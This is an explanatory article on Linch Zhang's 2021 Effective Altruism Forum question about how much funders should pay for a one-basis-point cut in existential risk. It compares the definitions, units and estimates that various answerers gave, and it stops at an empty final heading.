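# Linch Zhang's question on how much to pay for a 0.01% cut in existential risk

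## What the question asked and what its terms mean

An existential risk is the risk of a catastrophe that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential. Effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do the most good they can with the money and time they have, spends part of its funds on lowering such risks. In November 2021, Linch Zhang asked on the movement's discussion site, the Effective Altruism Forum, how much it should be willing to pay for a 0.01% cut in existential risk. That is a cut of one basis point, or 1 chance in 10,000. Zhang's own answer was about $100 million to $1 billion. Other people's answers ranged from $25 million to trillions of dollars, and much of that spread arose because they interpreted the question differently.

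According to Forethought's page *Linch Zhang*, Zhang is a former researcher at Rethink Priorities, which compares causes and advises funders, and now helps manage the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on existential risk. He gave Rethink Priorities as his example of who needed the figure. Such an organisation has to choose which risks to study, and studying a risk is of little use if every realistic way of reducing it costs more than any funder ought to pay. He thought the figure mattered less, though still somewhat, to individuals choosing between working on existential risk and earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate.

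Zhang's illustration used estimates from the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020). Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at about 1 in 1,000,000 from an asteroid and about 1 in 1,000 from climate change. If a basis point (1 in 10,000) is worth $X, then removing all asteroid risk, which is a hundredth of a basis point, is worth 1% of $X. Removing all climate risk, which is ten basis points, is worth 10 times $X. If $X is $100 million, removing all asteroid risk is worth $1 million and removing all climate risk is worth $1 billion. If every realistic asteroid project costs far more than $1 million, a researcher who cares only about the long-term future should not work on asteroids. Zhang allowed that there might be other reasons to study them, such as benefits to people alive now.

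Those ceilings are for removing a risk entirely, and a partial cut is worth a proportional share. In the discussion under the question, Zhang imagined a $100,000 project that would avert a tenth of all asteroid risk. That is exactly the break-even price at $100 million per basis point. He said he would consider it a pretty good deal, provided it had negligible downsides and someone outside the movement could carry it out with little supervision. He also pointed out that when the sums are this small, the hours people spend finding and assessing the project become a significant part of its cost.

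The ceilings depend on risk estimates that are very uncertain. MichaelA (2020), in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, quotes Ord's warning that each estimate could easily be too high or too low by a factor of 3, and doubts that even this is cautious enough. Even a factor of 3 puts the climate ceiling anywhere from about 3 to 30 times $X. Ord, in *The Precipice Revisited*, later judged the existential risk from climate change to be lower than when he wrote the book. This was partly because emissions are no longer heading for the worst scenario, and partly because climate scientists have narrowed the likely range of warming if carbon dioxide doubles, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. If he is right, climate work has a lower ceiling than the one in Zhang's example for any given X.

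### Conditions and units

Zhang wanted answers in 2021 dollars, or the equivalent in skilled people's time. He asked readers to assume that the money came from a large funder that shared the movement's aims and was "not too liquidity-constrained", and he named Open Philanthropy, then the movement's largest funder and since renamed Coefficient Giving. He was asking about willingness to spend at the margin, meaning the next dollars to be spent. He confirmed this when one reader asked whether a person thinking of earning to give should assume a smaller effect per dollar, because the movement already had billions to spend and the best opportunities would be gone by the time a new donor's money arrived.

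Zhang meant an absolute cut of 0.01 percentage points. A commenter asked whether he meant lowering the world's chance of ending from 3% to 2.99%, and he said yes, adding that he would also count catastrophes short of extinction, such as permanent dictatorships. A cut of 0.01% of the existing risk would be much smaller. Ord puts total existential risk this century at about 1 in 6, so by his estimate it would be about a sixth of the cut Zhang asked about.

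Zhang did not specify a period at first. When someone asked, he suggested the next 100 years, to match Ord's book. He did not add this to the question because so many people disagreed about the wording and he doubted that another edit would change their answers. The choice of period can change the quantity a great deal. Cutting the risk in every year of a century by one basis point removes close to 100 basis points when the yearly risk is low. In *Thresholds 1: What does good look like for longtermism?*, the charity evaluator SoGive later reviewed the replies and found that most people seemed to mean a single basis point this century, but that it was unclear. One answerer, Nuño Sempere, had given separate ranges for a yearly cut and a one-off cut.

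A basis point of cumulative risk over humanity's whole future is even harder to remove. SoGive worked through a case in which humanity could last at most another 800,000 years and faces the same risk in each century. At Ord's 1 in 6 per century, extinction within that time is practically certain. Lowering that cumulative risk from 100% to 99.99% requires cutting the risk per century to about 11 in 10,000 and keeping it there, a reduction of 1,656 basis points in every century. The per-century and cumulative measures are close only if the danger is concentrated in the present and humanity is safe once it gets through. At least one person who answered Zhang held a similar view. He was content with the 100-year window because he thought a world that reached 2121 without a catastrophe would very probably go on to do extremely well.

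People also quote the same rate in different units. At $100 million per basis point, $1 billion buys 10 basis points. A 100% chance of catastrophe is 10,000 basis points, so the rate is also $1 trillion per catastrophe averted.

| Price per basis point | Basis points per $1 billion | Price per catastrophe averted |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 100 | $100 billion |
| $100 million | 10 | $1 trillion |
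| $1 billion | 1 | $10 trillion |
| $10 billion | 0.1 | $100 trillion |

The last column expresses a rate. It does not mean that $1 trillion would eliminate existential risk, since the later basis points would presumably cost much more than the first.

The conversion also goes wrong when applied to averages of uncertain estimates. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (Nuño Sempere, 2026) mentions this problem in passing. Suppose a project is equally likely to cost $50 million or $500 million per basis point. Its average cost is $275 million per basis point, which converts to 3.6 basis points per billion dollars. But a billion dollars would buy either 20 basis points or 2, for an average of 11. A funder with a fixed sum who wants the largest expected cut in risk should use 11.

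### What counts as an existential catastrophe

Much of the early discussion under the question was about how to define existential risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2002 for risks whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Ord more briefly defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. According to Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, he deliberately left the threshold vague, saying only that the greater part of the potential is gone and very little remains.

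Zhang started from Bostrom's wording but found "drastically" too imprecise. He first suggested a cut-off at 90% of the value of an optimal future. A commenter replied that many long-lasting futures with far more value per year than the present world might still fall more than 99% short of the best that is physically possible, so a 90% rule would count them as existential catastrophes. Zhang then lowered the threshold, and in his final wording an existential catastrophe permanently holds the value of Earth-originating intelligent life below 50% of what it "would otherwise be capable of". Extinction (0%) and a future filled with as much suffering as possible (−100%) are special cases.

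The new wording also drew an objection, because it compares an actual outcome with a possible one, and the two may be far apart even without a catastrophe. Suppose humanity's best possible future has a value of 100, and its expected future, given ordinary human failings, has a value of 30. The expected future is already below the 50% line, so it is hard to say what a catastrophe would have to do to *cause* the shortfall. The commenter who objected wondered whether even extinction would clearly meet the description.

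One can repair this by measuring against what people expect, with extinction as the yardstick. The philosopher Hilary Greaves does so in one of the definitions she surveys (Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, covers several). An event C is an existential catastrophe if

E(now) − E(after C) > α × [E(now) − E(after extinction)]

where E is the expected value of the future and α is a large fraction. Extinction always passes, since it causes the whole of the loss on the right-hand side and α is less than 1. In the example above, let extinction leave a value of 0 and let a permanent dictatorship leave 10 of the expected 30. The dictatorship destroys two thirds of what extinction would destroy, so it counts if α is 50% and does not if α is 90%. Greaves thinks either value reasonable, because the concept itself is vague to about that degree.

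The choice of threshold matters little to the price if one thinks that nearly all possible futures are either close to worthless or close to the best achievable, because every threshold then divides them in the same way. One participant in the thread held that value is roughly binary. Another disagreed, but still expected to give similar answers at thresholds of 1%, 10%, 50%, 90% and 99%, because most of the catastrophes he had in mind would destroy far more than 99% of the potential.

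Two days after posting, Zhang moved the argument to a separate question, *How would you define "existential risk?"* (Linch, 2021), which described Bostrom's definition as poetic but "more than a bit vague" and invited alternatives. One reply argued that the exact percentage mattered little compared with what humanity's potential is and what it means to lose it. Ord's definition leaves those questions to whatever moral theories turn out to deserve belief. It purposely does not settle, for instance, whether humanity would lose its potential by staying on Earth forever.

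The commenter who had objected to the 50% rule proposed asking about extinction alone. In the commenter's example, an enormous asteroid has a 0.01% chance of hitting the Earth and would certainly kill everyone if it did. Nobody else will notice it in time, and the question is whether a funder should pay $X to deflect it. For other catastrophes, the funder can separately estimate how bad each would be compared with extinction and scale the price. This is the cleanest version of the question that anyone offered. Under Zhang's wording, two catastrophes of very different severity can both qualify, so a basis point of "existential risk" has no single right price.

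The asteroid in this version is independent of every other danger, so deflecting it achieves nothing if something else destroys humanity this century. If the chance of that is r, deflecting the asteroid raises the chance of survival by 0.01% × (1 − r). The gain is 0.99 of a basis point if r is 1%, 0.83 at Ord's 1 in 6, and 0.5 at 50%. Other risks exclude one another. The commenter's example was research on worlds in which AI advances suddenly and on worlds in which it advances slowly. Only one of those worlds can come about, so a basis point removed from either comes off the total in full. He thought funders more often face independent risks, but that the distinction hardly mattered for the replies already posted, since most people seemed to be assuming a low total risk. For someone who believes the total is near 50%, the adjustment for independent risks halves the price.

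### What a basis point is worth and what it costs

The "dollar value" of a basis point can mean the reduction's worth, which is how much good it does, expressed in money. It can also mean the reduction's price, which is what a funder would have to pay to get the same reduction elsewhere. This ambiguity causes more disagreement than any of the definitions above.

Sempere explains the difference with headphones. He once estimated that good headphones were worth between $6,000 and $100,000 to him in better mental health and productivity. He is fairly sure he would pay $6,000 if there were no other way to get them. But shops sell excellent headphones for under $500, so paying $6,000 would be a mistake even if his estimate of their worth is right.

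He finds two ways of working out worth in discussions of existential risk. One multiplies the lives at stake by what a life is worth to the person living it, which he puts at $50,000 to $100,000 a year or more. The other multiplies them by about $5,000, the cost of saving a life through the best global health charities. The second figure is useful to a donor choosing between global health and existential risk. A donor choosing among existential risk projects needs the price instead. Sempere suspects that confusing worth with price has led people to overvalue longtermist projects, those aimed at improving the long-term future.

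Suppose a funder has $200 million and believes that removing one basis point of existential risk is worth $1 billion. Four projects would each remove one basis point, at costs of $50 million, $60 million, $90 million and $200 million. All of them cost far less than they are worth. But if the funder chooses the $200 million project for that reason, it removes only one basis point, while the other three together would remove three for the same money. The funder needs a funding bar, the highest price per basis point it will accept, and here the bar must be between $90 million and $200 million. The $1 billion doesn't affect this bar, and would set it only if the funder could afford every project that cost less than $1 billion per basis point.

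Zhang's conditions can be read either way on this point. A funder that is "not too liquidity-constrained" is more naturally one that can pay promptly but still has finite funds, though the phrase could also mean one that can pay the full worth of the cut. A commenter asked whether he had in mind the movement's actual spending, from a pot of perhaps $50 billion, or what a central planner of the whole world ought to spend. Zhang said he meant the movement's actual spending, and that he did not see much sense in fantasising about being the planner.

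## Answers based on what else the money could buy

Zhang and several people who replied to him estimated how much to pay for a 0.01% cut in existential risk by asking what else the money could buy. That is the right question for a funder with a fixed budget, but nobody has measured how much a grant reduces existential risk, so they each relied on personal judgement for the key numbers. Their answers range from $25 million to $1 billion. A researcher at Open Philanthropy gave a much higher figure, $20 billion, but for a different purpose.

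### Zhang's sliding scale

Zhang called his own thoughts "very fragile" and gave different advice at different prices. At about $100 million per basis point, he was comfortable saying that funders should pay if the estimate was "resilient", meaning that further research would be unlikely to change it much. At about $300 million, he leaned towards paying if the opportunity would otherwise disappear, but wanted more research first if it could wait. At about $1 billion, he leaned weakly towards not yet paying for the whole project, but favoured research and seed funding. Far above $10 billion, he would reject the project and usually wouldn't want researchers to spend long on it. He didn't say what to do between $1 billion and $10 billion.

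Zhang favored putting some money into projects that looked too expensive, because research might change the estimate and the movement might have more to spend later. Governments or billionaires outside the movement might also pay for a project once someone had done the groundwork, especially if the case for it was simple. His extreme example was a guaranteed plan to solve AI risk for $100 trillion. Ord puts the existential risk from AI at about 1 in 10 this century, so such a plan would cost roughly $100 billion per basis point. Zhang thought it would be worth researching even though the movement could never pay for it. He would not want people to spend much time on an equally expensive plan for a much smaller risk.

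When a reader asked where the numbers came from, Zhang said he had worked backwards from one project. Over the previous few years, people had gone from thinking it was a bad idea to fund the project to thinking it was a good one, although as far as he knew nobody had learned anything important about it. If the project was the same, the most that funders would pay per basis point must have risen. For example, if the project cost $100 million per basis point, that limit had gone from below $100 million to above it.

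This only works if one knows how much risk the funders thought the project would remove. Zhang had his own estimate, which he suspected was too high. If he thinks a $100 million project removes one basis point of risk and the funders think it removes half of one, they have accepted a price of $200 million per basis point. He raised his figures for that reason, then raised them again because he expected the movement to receive more money than they implied.

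Another reader asked which project it was, and Zhang declined to say, so nobody else can check what it cost or how much risk he thought it removed. Nobody else can check whether the funders changed their minds because of the price, either. They might have found better people to run it. A grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund gave Zhang similar numbers in an informal conversation, which offers some support, but the grantmaker's reasoning isn't available either. Sempere describes Zhang's range as a gut feeling about the pool of grants, and Zhang later warned against relying on it too heavily.

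### Dividing the money by the risk

A friend of Zhang's reached similar, slightly lower figures. The friend divided all the funds available to the movement by the remaining existential risk to get an average price, then adjusted it for the margin, because the last projects a funder pays for are worse than the average one.

Zhang did not report the friend's inputs. A figure of $50 billion for the movement's funds came up several times in the discussion, and Ord's total risk is 1 in 6, or about 1,667 basis points. With these as illustrative inputs, the average is $30 million per basis point. If the last projects cost three times the average, the funding bar is $90 million.

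The $30 million is the average the movement could pay per basis point if it spent all its money on removing all existential risk. It isn't evidence that anyone can cut risk by a basis point for that price. If $50 billion would remove only a tenth of the risk, the average price would be $300 million. Oddly, the method also halves the price to $15 million if the risk is 1 in 3 instead of 1 in 6, although a more dangerous world isn't necessarily cheaper to make safe.

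Sempere did the same division using ranges, with $3 billion to $15 billion of funds and a risk of 7% to 30%, and got a mean of about $5.4 million per basis point. This is far below $30 million mainly because he counted less money. He estimated that Open Philanthropy had around $10 billion, not all of which would go to existential risk. He treats the result as an ambitious target, a price at which a funder should eagerly buy a basis point of risk reduction. That seems better than treating it as the most a funder should pay, because a project can cost several times more and still be the best one available.

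### Skade's thought experiment

Simon Skade asked how much more likely an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years would become if the movement lost some of its money. He assumed that the movement had $50 billion and that reducing existential risk does far more good than anything else the money could buy. The price of reducing the risk by one basis point is then the amount of money whose loss would raise it by one basis point.

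Skade invited readers to write down their own guesses before looking at his. He put the risk at 10% if the movement lost nothing and 10.13% if it lost $2 billion. The loss adds 13 basis points, and he thought the increase would be roughly even over a sum that small, so

price per basis point = $2 billion ÷ 13 ≈ $154 million.

He also guessed that losing all $50 billion would raise the risk to 17%, an increase of 700 basis points at an average of only about $71 million per basis point. The gap comes from diminishing returns, since a movement that loses $2 billion drops its least effective projects, while one that loses everything drops its best ones too. Skade also guessed the effect of losing $5 billion, $10 billion and $20 billion. The differences between successive guesses give the price he implicitly put on each slice of the money, starting with the best uses.

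| Slice of the $50 billion | Fall in risk | Price per basis point |
|---|---|---|
| First $30 billion | 17% to 12% | $60 million |
| Next $10 billion | 12% to 10.8% | $83 million |
| Next $5 billion | 10.8% to 10.35% | $111 million |
| Next $3 billion | 10.35% to 10.13% | $136 million |
| Last $2 billion | 10.13% to 10% | $154 million |

Skade's answer is higher than the illustrative $30 million above for two reasons. Dividing $50 billion by his full 17% gives $29 million per 0.01% cut, but he thinks the money removes only 7 of those 17 percentage points, which raises the average to $71 million. Each 0.01% cut bought with the last $2 billion costs a little over twice that average, or $154 million.

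The weak point in Skade's answer is that small changes in his risk estimate change the price a lot. If he had written 10.1% instead of 10.13%, his price would have been $200 million, and 10.2% would have made it $100 million. It's hard to believe anyone can tell these percentages apart by introspection. The guess about losing everything is easier to make, since 10% and 17% feel different, but it gives the average price, and a funder needs the marginal price.

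Skade suspected that most of what the movement was funding cut risk by more than one basis point per $154 million. He doubted that the last of the $50 billion would do much better than that, so he thought funders should accept every project that beat it. He also added a correction for anyone who cares about risk beyond the next 100 years, because some of the worlds that survive this century will be destroyed later. If the chance of that is z, he divides the price by 1 − z, so a later risk of 50% raises his $154 million to $308 million.

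### Whether good projects can absorb more money

Oliver Habryka, a grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund, gave a "very rough gut estimate" of $1 billion. He thought the figure at the margin was probably higher. He was sure the movement was already funding projects much more cost-effective than that, but he saw very little hope of greatly expanding them without making them worse. He thought the movement had plenty of money but was short of other things.

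A funding bar can therefore be far above the price of a funder's favourite projects. Suppose a funder has $2 billion, and its favourite projects cost $50 million per basis point of risk removed but can absorb only $500 million. That $500 million removes 10 basis points. If everything else costs $1 billion per basis point, the remaining $1.5 billion removes another 1.5. The average price is then about $174 million per basis point, but the bar is $1 billion. On Skade's numbers, the price rises gradually, to about 2.6 times its starting level by the last of the money. Habryka expects a more sudden rise.

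Some evidence from Open Philanthropy supports Habryka on the shortage of projects. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*, Cotra, then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, said that its longtermist side was finding substantially fewer grants than it wanted because the fields were so small. But if good projects are likely to be more plentiful later, a funder can keep its money instead of paying $1 billion for a basis point now. Cotra expected this of AI in particular. She thought the best opportunities would come roughly five to ten years before AI transformed the world, when the dangers would be clearer and more people would want to work on them. Habryka's figure makes most sense for someone who doubts that enough cheap projects will ever appear.

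Zach Stein-Perlman thought a basis point was much cheaper. He first guessed $50 million, if the money went to a well-chosen mix of technical AI safety research, AI governance research, and building the movement around them. Since not all longtermist money is so well directed, he put the price at about $100 million for longtermist funding as a whole.

He then decided that both figures were too high. He had asked himself what sum he would feel "pretty comfortable" saying could buy a basis point, which encouraged a high estimate. So he applied a reversal test, imagining taking $100 million away from longtermist work in exchange for one basis point, and found that he would "absolutely not" do it. If $100 million were the right price, he should have been indifferent. He looked for a sum that he would be uneasy about trading in either direction, and came down to $25 million of well-directed money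 or $50 million of ordinary longtermist funding. For comparison, he said that the Long-Term Future Fund had spent less than $6 million in its history. He suspected that other people had overestimated for the same reason and urged them to try the test.

Zhang replied that he felt a lot better about taking money from Open Philanthropy than from existing longtermist organisations, and that this was "probably" indicative of something. The likely reason is that an organisation that loses $100 million has to dismiss people already doing useful work, while a foundation with billions in reserve gives up grants it has yet to find. The result of the test therefore depends on whose money one imagines taking, which may also explain part of the gap between Stein-Perlman and Skade, who also considered a loss but arrived at $154 million. Skade took his $2 billion from the movement as a whole, and Stein-Perlman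 had said that the price would be substantially higher if one counted money outside longtermism, because that money does little to reduce existential risk.

Stein-Perlman's reason for going lower and Habryka's reason for going higher are both sensible, but their figures differ by a factor of 40. The test can catch a particular bias, but it can't settle the disagreement, because someone who shared Habryka's view of the value of marginal spending could give up $100 million from a large reserve without much regret.

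### Cotra's $20 billion

In the same interview, Cotra estimated a cost of about $200 trillion per world saved, or $20 billion per basis point. Zhang took this to be Open Philanthropy's funding bar and was "very confused". It was 20 to 200 times his own range, and Open Philanthropy's grants did not look like those of a funder willing to pay so much. At $20 billion per basis point, the movement's entire $50 billion would remove 2.5 basis points, compared with Skade's guess of 700.

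Zhang wondered whether grantmakers might be about 100 times less optimistic than he was about reducing risks other than AI. Another commenter offered a simpler explanation, that Cotra had meant the figure as a conservative estimate for one kind of project. A further reply confirmed this, as does the interview.

Cotra was describing Open Philanthropy's "last dollar project." If returns diminish, the last dollar a funder gives away will do the least good, and each dollar it spends today leaves one fewer to spend at the end. The funder should therefore fund everything that does more good per dollar than its last dollar would, and save the rest of its money. To apply this rule, it needs some idea of what the last dollar will buy. For global poverty, Open Philanthropy could use GiveDirectly as the benchmark, since the charity gives cash to very poor people and could absorb all of the foundation's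 money at roughly constant returns. Cotra was looking for a longtermist equivalent.

She settled on research to speed up the response to new pathogens. Biotechnology is expensive and already employs many people whom a funder could pay to do useful work, whereas AI safety was too small a field to reliably absorb such sums. Developing a vaccine or antiviral for a new virus and starting to distribute it took several months to a year, and she thought heavy spending might cut this to a month or a few weeks. The money could fund vaccines that work against whole families of viruses, tools for detecting and sequencing a virus on the spot, and stockpiles.

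Her calculation assumed that humanity will eventually develop this ability. Extra funding brings it forward by several months or a year, which removes a share of the biological risk in that period. She did not give her inputs in the interview, but illustrative ones can produce a figure of this size. Ord puts the existential risk from engineered pandemics at about 1 in 30 this century, or roughly 3.3 basis points a year. If a fast response would remove a tenth of that risk, having it one year earlier would remove a third of a basis point. If the programme cost $6.7 billion, that would be $20 billion per basis point.

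Cotra told her interviewer that "we were aiming for this to be conservative". She thought that work on AI risk was more cost-effective at the time, and that the longtermist money would probably end up spread over several areas. The aim was to find out whether the longtermist side, if given the whole budget, could spend it all on something reasonable. Vasco Grilo (2022), in *Longterm cost-effectiveness of Founders Pledge’s Climate Change Fund*, lists the $20 billion as Open Philanthropy's bar, but notes that the true bar must be more demanding.

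Zhang asked what use a conservative estimate was. A funder that knew its last dollar would do *at most* a certain amount of good could accept any project that did more per dollar. A funder that knows only that its last dollar will do *at least* a certain amount can only rule out projects that do less. If Open Philanthropy can always buy a 0.01% cut in existential risk for $20 billion, it should never pay more than that, but a project that achieves the same cut for $5 billion could still be a poor buy.

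The commenter replied that the estimate at least gave a floor, and that even at $20 billion per basis point, longtermist work was far better than the global health charities recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator. Zhang was less sure, because averting a certain catastrophe at that rate would cost $200 trillion, or $25,000 for each of the 8 billion people alive. He roughly reckoned that this is about five times what the Against Malaria Foundation needs to save a life. At that price, longtermist work is better than global health work only for someone who also gives weight to future people, which he pointed out is a question of values. The commenter accepted this and narrowed the claim to say that anyone who already thinks the long-term future matters a lot should also believe that longtermist projects can spend at least $10 billion very effectively. Sempere likewise reads Cotra's figure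 as a comparison with global development, not as a bar for choosing among existential risk projects.

When she gave the interview, Cotra had just started on a second estimate, which focused on AI and divided the money among ten projects that could each use a tenth of it. It was meant to be a best guess of how Open Philanthropy would actually spend most of its longtermist funds, which would have been much closer to what Zhang was asking for.

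## Answers based on the value of the lives saved

Zhang had converted Cotra's $20 billion into a cost per life to compare it with malaria charities. Kirsten Horton, a British civil servant, did the reverse: she started from the cost of saving a life and calculated how much a one-basis-point cut in existential risk would be worth. Others repeated her calculation with different inputs and got results from $34 million to thousands of trillions of dollars.

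### Horton's sum

Horton counted 7 billion people. A 0.01% cut in the chance that they all die saves 700,000 lives on average across the possible outcomes. She estimated that saving a life through the best charities costs roughly $5,000.

7 billion × 0.0001 × $5,000 = $3.5 billion

The $5,000 figure is still about right. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* (2025) estimates that its four recommended programmes save a life for $3,500 to $5,500 on average. For a population of 8 billion, that makes a 0.01% cut in existential risk worth $2.8 billion to $4.4 billion.

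Horton offered her figure of $3.5 billion per basis point as the most that a funder with perfect knowledge should pay, even one with little concern for future people. At that price, work on existential risk saves as many present lives per dollar as the charities do. Above it, the charities save more. Her figure measures what a basis point is worth rather than its price. Skade raised this objection before working out his own figure of $154 million.

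In *How many EA 2021 $s would you trade off against a 0.01%* (2021), Zhang told Horton that her figure could be higher, because killing 8 billion people may be much more than twice as bad as killing 4 billion if the end of humanity is a loss beyond the deaths themselves. He also gave reasons to go lower. Some projects would save far fewer than 8 billion present people, such as work to help civilisation recover from a disaster, or anything whose benefits come mostly after 20 years. The movement also had much less money than the sum implied. Horton agreed with all these points. She added that about $3 billion sounded right compared with other things governments pay for. Someone replied that governments seemed far less efficient than that.

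The delay matters a great deal over a century. A commenter on Eli Lifland's post *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* pointed out that future people gradually replace the present population, and that those who remain have fewer years left to lose. If the danger is the same in every year of the century and today's population dies off steadily over 80 years, on average only 40% of today's people would be alive when a catastrophe came, and Horton's $3.5 billion would fall to $1.4 billion.

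Another commenter there, who had written about the subject for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, stressed that each further reduction would cost more. He thought it might be possible to remove the first percentage point of existential risk for $10 billion, which is $100 million per basis point. The next might cost $100 billion or more, or at least $1 billion per basis point. He calculated that GiveWell's charities become the better buy once a basis point costs more than $2.34 billion. Someone who counts only present lives could therefore favour reducing existential risk now and buying malaria nets after another few hundred billion dollars of spending.

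SoGive did the same calculation at £5,000 a life and got £4 billion per basis point. It guessed that most of the answers to Zhang were lower because people had reduced their figures to account for uncertainty. A simpler explanation is that most people were estimating a price, while Horton's method gives the value of the lives saved.

### Adding future people

Sempere extended Horton's sum to future generations. He assumed a constant population of N people and put a value of $X on each year of a person's life. He then counted each year for slightly less than the one before, by a fraction d, the discount rate. Year i counts for (1 − d)^i of the first year, and the weights of all the years add up to 1/d. The whole future is therefore worth N × X ÷ d, and a 0.01% chance of it is worth

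0.0001 × N × X ÷ d.

The formula in the thread starts with 0.01, which would make every answer 100 times too large, but Sempere's calculations correctly use 0.0001.

| Population | Value of a year of life | Discount rate | Worth of a basis point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | $5,000 | 5% | $70 billion |
| 10 billion | $10,000 | 3% | $333 billion |
| 10 billion | $10,000 | 0.01% | $100 trillion |

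The discount rate, d, can reflect less concern for future people or an unavoidable yearly risk of extinction. Either way, 1/d is effectively the number of future years that count, which is 20 years at 5%, 33 at 3% and 10,000 at 0.01%. The last two rows of the table differ only in this rate, and the lower rate makes the answer 300 times larger. Sempere used the lowest rate for a planner of the whole world because he personally gives future people almost the same weight as present ones.

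Sempere's $70 billion is 20 times Horton's figure, but Horton uses $5,000 as the cost of saving a life, while Sempere uses it as the value of one year of life. If saving a life adds 40 years, the charities' price is $125 per year, and the first row of the table falls to $1.75 billion. At a 5% discount rate, the rise from $3.5 billion to $70 billion therefore comes from valuing a year of life more highly, not from counting future people.

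Another problem Sempere noticed is that the value of cutting a yearly risk depends on how much risk remains. If humanity faces the same risk every year, it can expect to last 1/risk years. A permanent cut from 0.02% to 0.01% a year raises that expected lifespan from 5,000 years to 10,000, while a cut from 3% to 2.99% raises it only from 33.3 years to 33.4. He built two more models to account for this, with ranges instead of single values as inputs. SoGive reports the results as $99 billion to $330 trillion for a one-off cut of a basis point over a century, and $16 trillion to $3,800 trillion for a cut in every year.

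A commenter accepted the mathematics but thought the model was not much help because a constant population was so unrealistic. He added that the value of an endless future varies wildly even between reasonable discount rates. Sempere did not disagree, though he thought assuming a constant population would, if anything, give too low a value. He later described his results as upper bounds "which don't bind", because a funder could probably buy the same cut much more cheaply. This is compatible with his earlier remark, which was about what the future is worth rather than what a funder has to pay. Even $70 billion was more than the roughly $50 billion that the whole movement had.

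### Value under a budget

One answerer thought Zhang should start from the value of the lives a project would save, rather than from a price for a 0.01% cut. Suppose N people face an existential risk r, and a project removes a fraction δ of that risk. In expectation, rN people die without the project and (1 − δ)rN die with it, so it saves δrN lives. The funder should be willing to pay up to the value of those lives. If r is 1 in 6 and the project removes 0.06% of it, the risk falls by 0.01 percentage points, and valuing each life at $5,000 gives Horton's answer again.

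Zhang replied that "cost =/= value", and that the movement had far less money than this model implied. The answerer asked whether he had taken intermediate microeconomics, since getting the most value from a limited budget is one of its central ideas. A funder should pay for a project if its cost is no more than its value. If the budget can't cover every such project, the funder should divide it among causes to get the most total value. Zhang said he would love to read a longer explanation, but that using the model to answer his question would be more worthwhile.

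Let λ be the good done by the funder's last dollar, measured in dollars' worth of good per dollar spent. The most the funder should pay for a new project is its value, v, divided by λ. If a basis point is worth $3.5 billion and the last dollar does $35 worth of good, the funder should pay at most $100 million for a basis point. Horton's $3.5 billion and Zhang's $100 million are therefore consistent. The answerer was right about the principle, but it can't be used to set a price without an estimate of λ.

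### Kiely's reverse calculation

William Kiely used an estimate from Ben Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, who expected the Long-Term Future Fund to be perhaps 10 to 100 times as cost-effective as a global health fund. Kiely assumed that the global health fund could save a young child's life for $4,250, using GiveWell's figure. On Todd's guess, giving $4,250 to the Long-Term Future Fund would do as much good as saving 10 to 100 lives.

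Kiely then assumed that all this good consists of saving people from extinction in the next 100 years, and that extinction would kill 8 billion people. Cutting the risk by one basis point would save 800,000 lives in expectation, which would cost $3.4 billion at the global health price. Dividing by 100 and by 10 gives a range of $34 million to $340 million per basis point.

Kiely called this "a wrong method (writing the bottom line first)". He had assumed how cost-effective the grants were and worked out what a basis point would have to cost for that to be true. The calculation doesn't test whether the grants reduce risk at all, and it leaves out two ways they might do good, by preventing disasters short of extinction and by preserving the chance of future generations. If Todd had counted those benefits, fewer of his 10 to 100 lives would come from preventing extinction, and a basis point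 would cost more. If 99% of the value lay in future generations, for instance, the range would become $3.4 billion to $34 billion.

The result is close to Zhang's $100 million, but the agreement is weak evidence because both figures rest on impressions of the same small group of grants. Todd's guess was also about a small fund. The Long-Term Future Fund had spent less than $6 million in its history, which even at Kiely's lowest price would have bought less than a fifth of a basis point. The guess may not hold for the next $34 million, let alone $340 million.

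### Later comparisons with global health

In 2023 Horton's calculation reappeared on the Forum in a smaller unit, the "microdoom", a one-in-a-million chance of an existential catastrophe. Averting one saves 8,000 of the 8 billion people alive in expectation, which is worth $40 million at $5,000 a life. A basis point is 100 microdooms, so cutting the risk by that much is worth $4 billion.

The unit was part of an argument about careers in AI safety. In the simplest of three models, expanding the field from 350 people to 10,000 lowers existential risk by 10 percentage points, so each new person averts about 10 microdooms. That makes a career worth $400 million, but only because the model assumes the field can remove so much risk. A critic objected to the comparison with GiveWell, whose estimates draw on much stronger evidence. The critic cited Holden Karnofsky, who had argued in 2011, while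 at GiveWell, that donors should not take estimates of expected value literally.

In a more careful comparison for Rethink Priorities (2023), Laura Duffy found that an existential risk project is about ten times as cost-effective as malaria nets if it removes 1.5 basis points of risk per billion dollars, or one basis point for $667 million. She gave equal weight to everyone living in the next 120 to 180 years, roughly until her grandchildren or great-great-grandchildren die, and no weight to anyone living later. She left animals out when valuing a cut in existential risk. She also assumed that the population and its quality of life would stay near present levels or rise slightly, and that returns would not diminish.

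On these assumptions, nets become the better buy at somewhere between $6 billion and $7 billion, about twice Horton's figure. At Zhang's $1 billion, the risk reduction would still be a better buy than nets, but less than ten times as good.

Duffy's model also allows for projects that have no effect or raise the risk. She imagined spending $100 million on each of twelve projects, two of which achieve about 1.5 basis points of risk reduction per billion dollars. Both have a 90% chance of affecting the risk. If they do, one has a 90% chance of lowering it, by 0.5 to 5 basis points per billion dollars, while the other has only a 55% chance of lowering it, but by 1 to 10 basis points.

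The two projects are almost equally good to a funder who cares only about the average result. But if the funder is even slightly averse to doing harm or making no difference, the project with the 55% chance is worse than doing nothing. The other project is still better than doing nothing, though nets are about ten times better in one of the two versions of this test. A funder could therefore reasonably support one project and reject another with the same price per basis point.

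Campaigns to free hens from cages are another alternative, besides nets. When Duffy used Rethink Priorities' own estimates of how much animals can suffer, these campaigns did about six times as much good per dollar as either project.

### Pricing a life at $10 million

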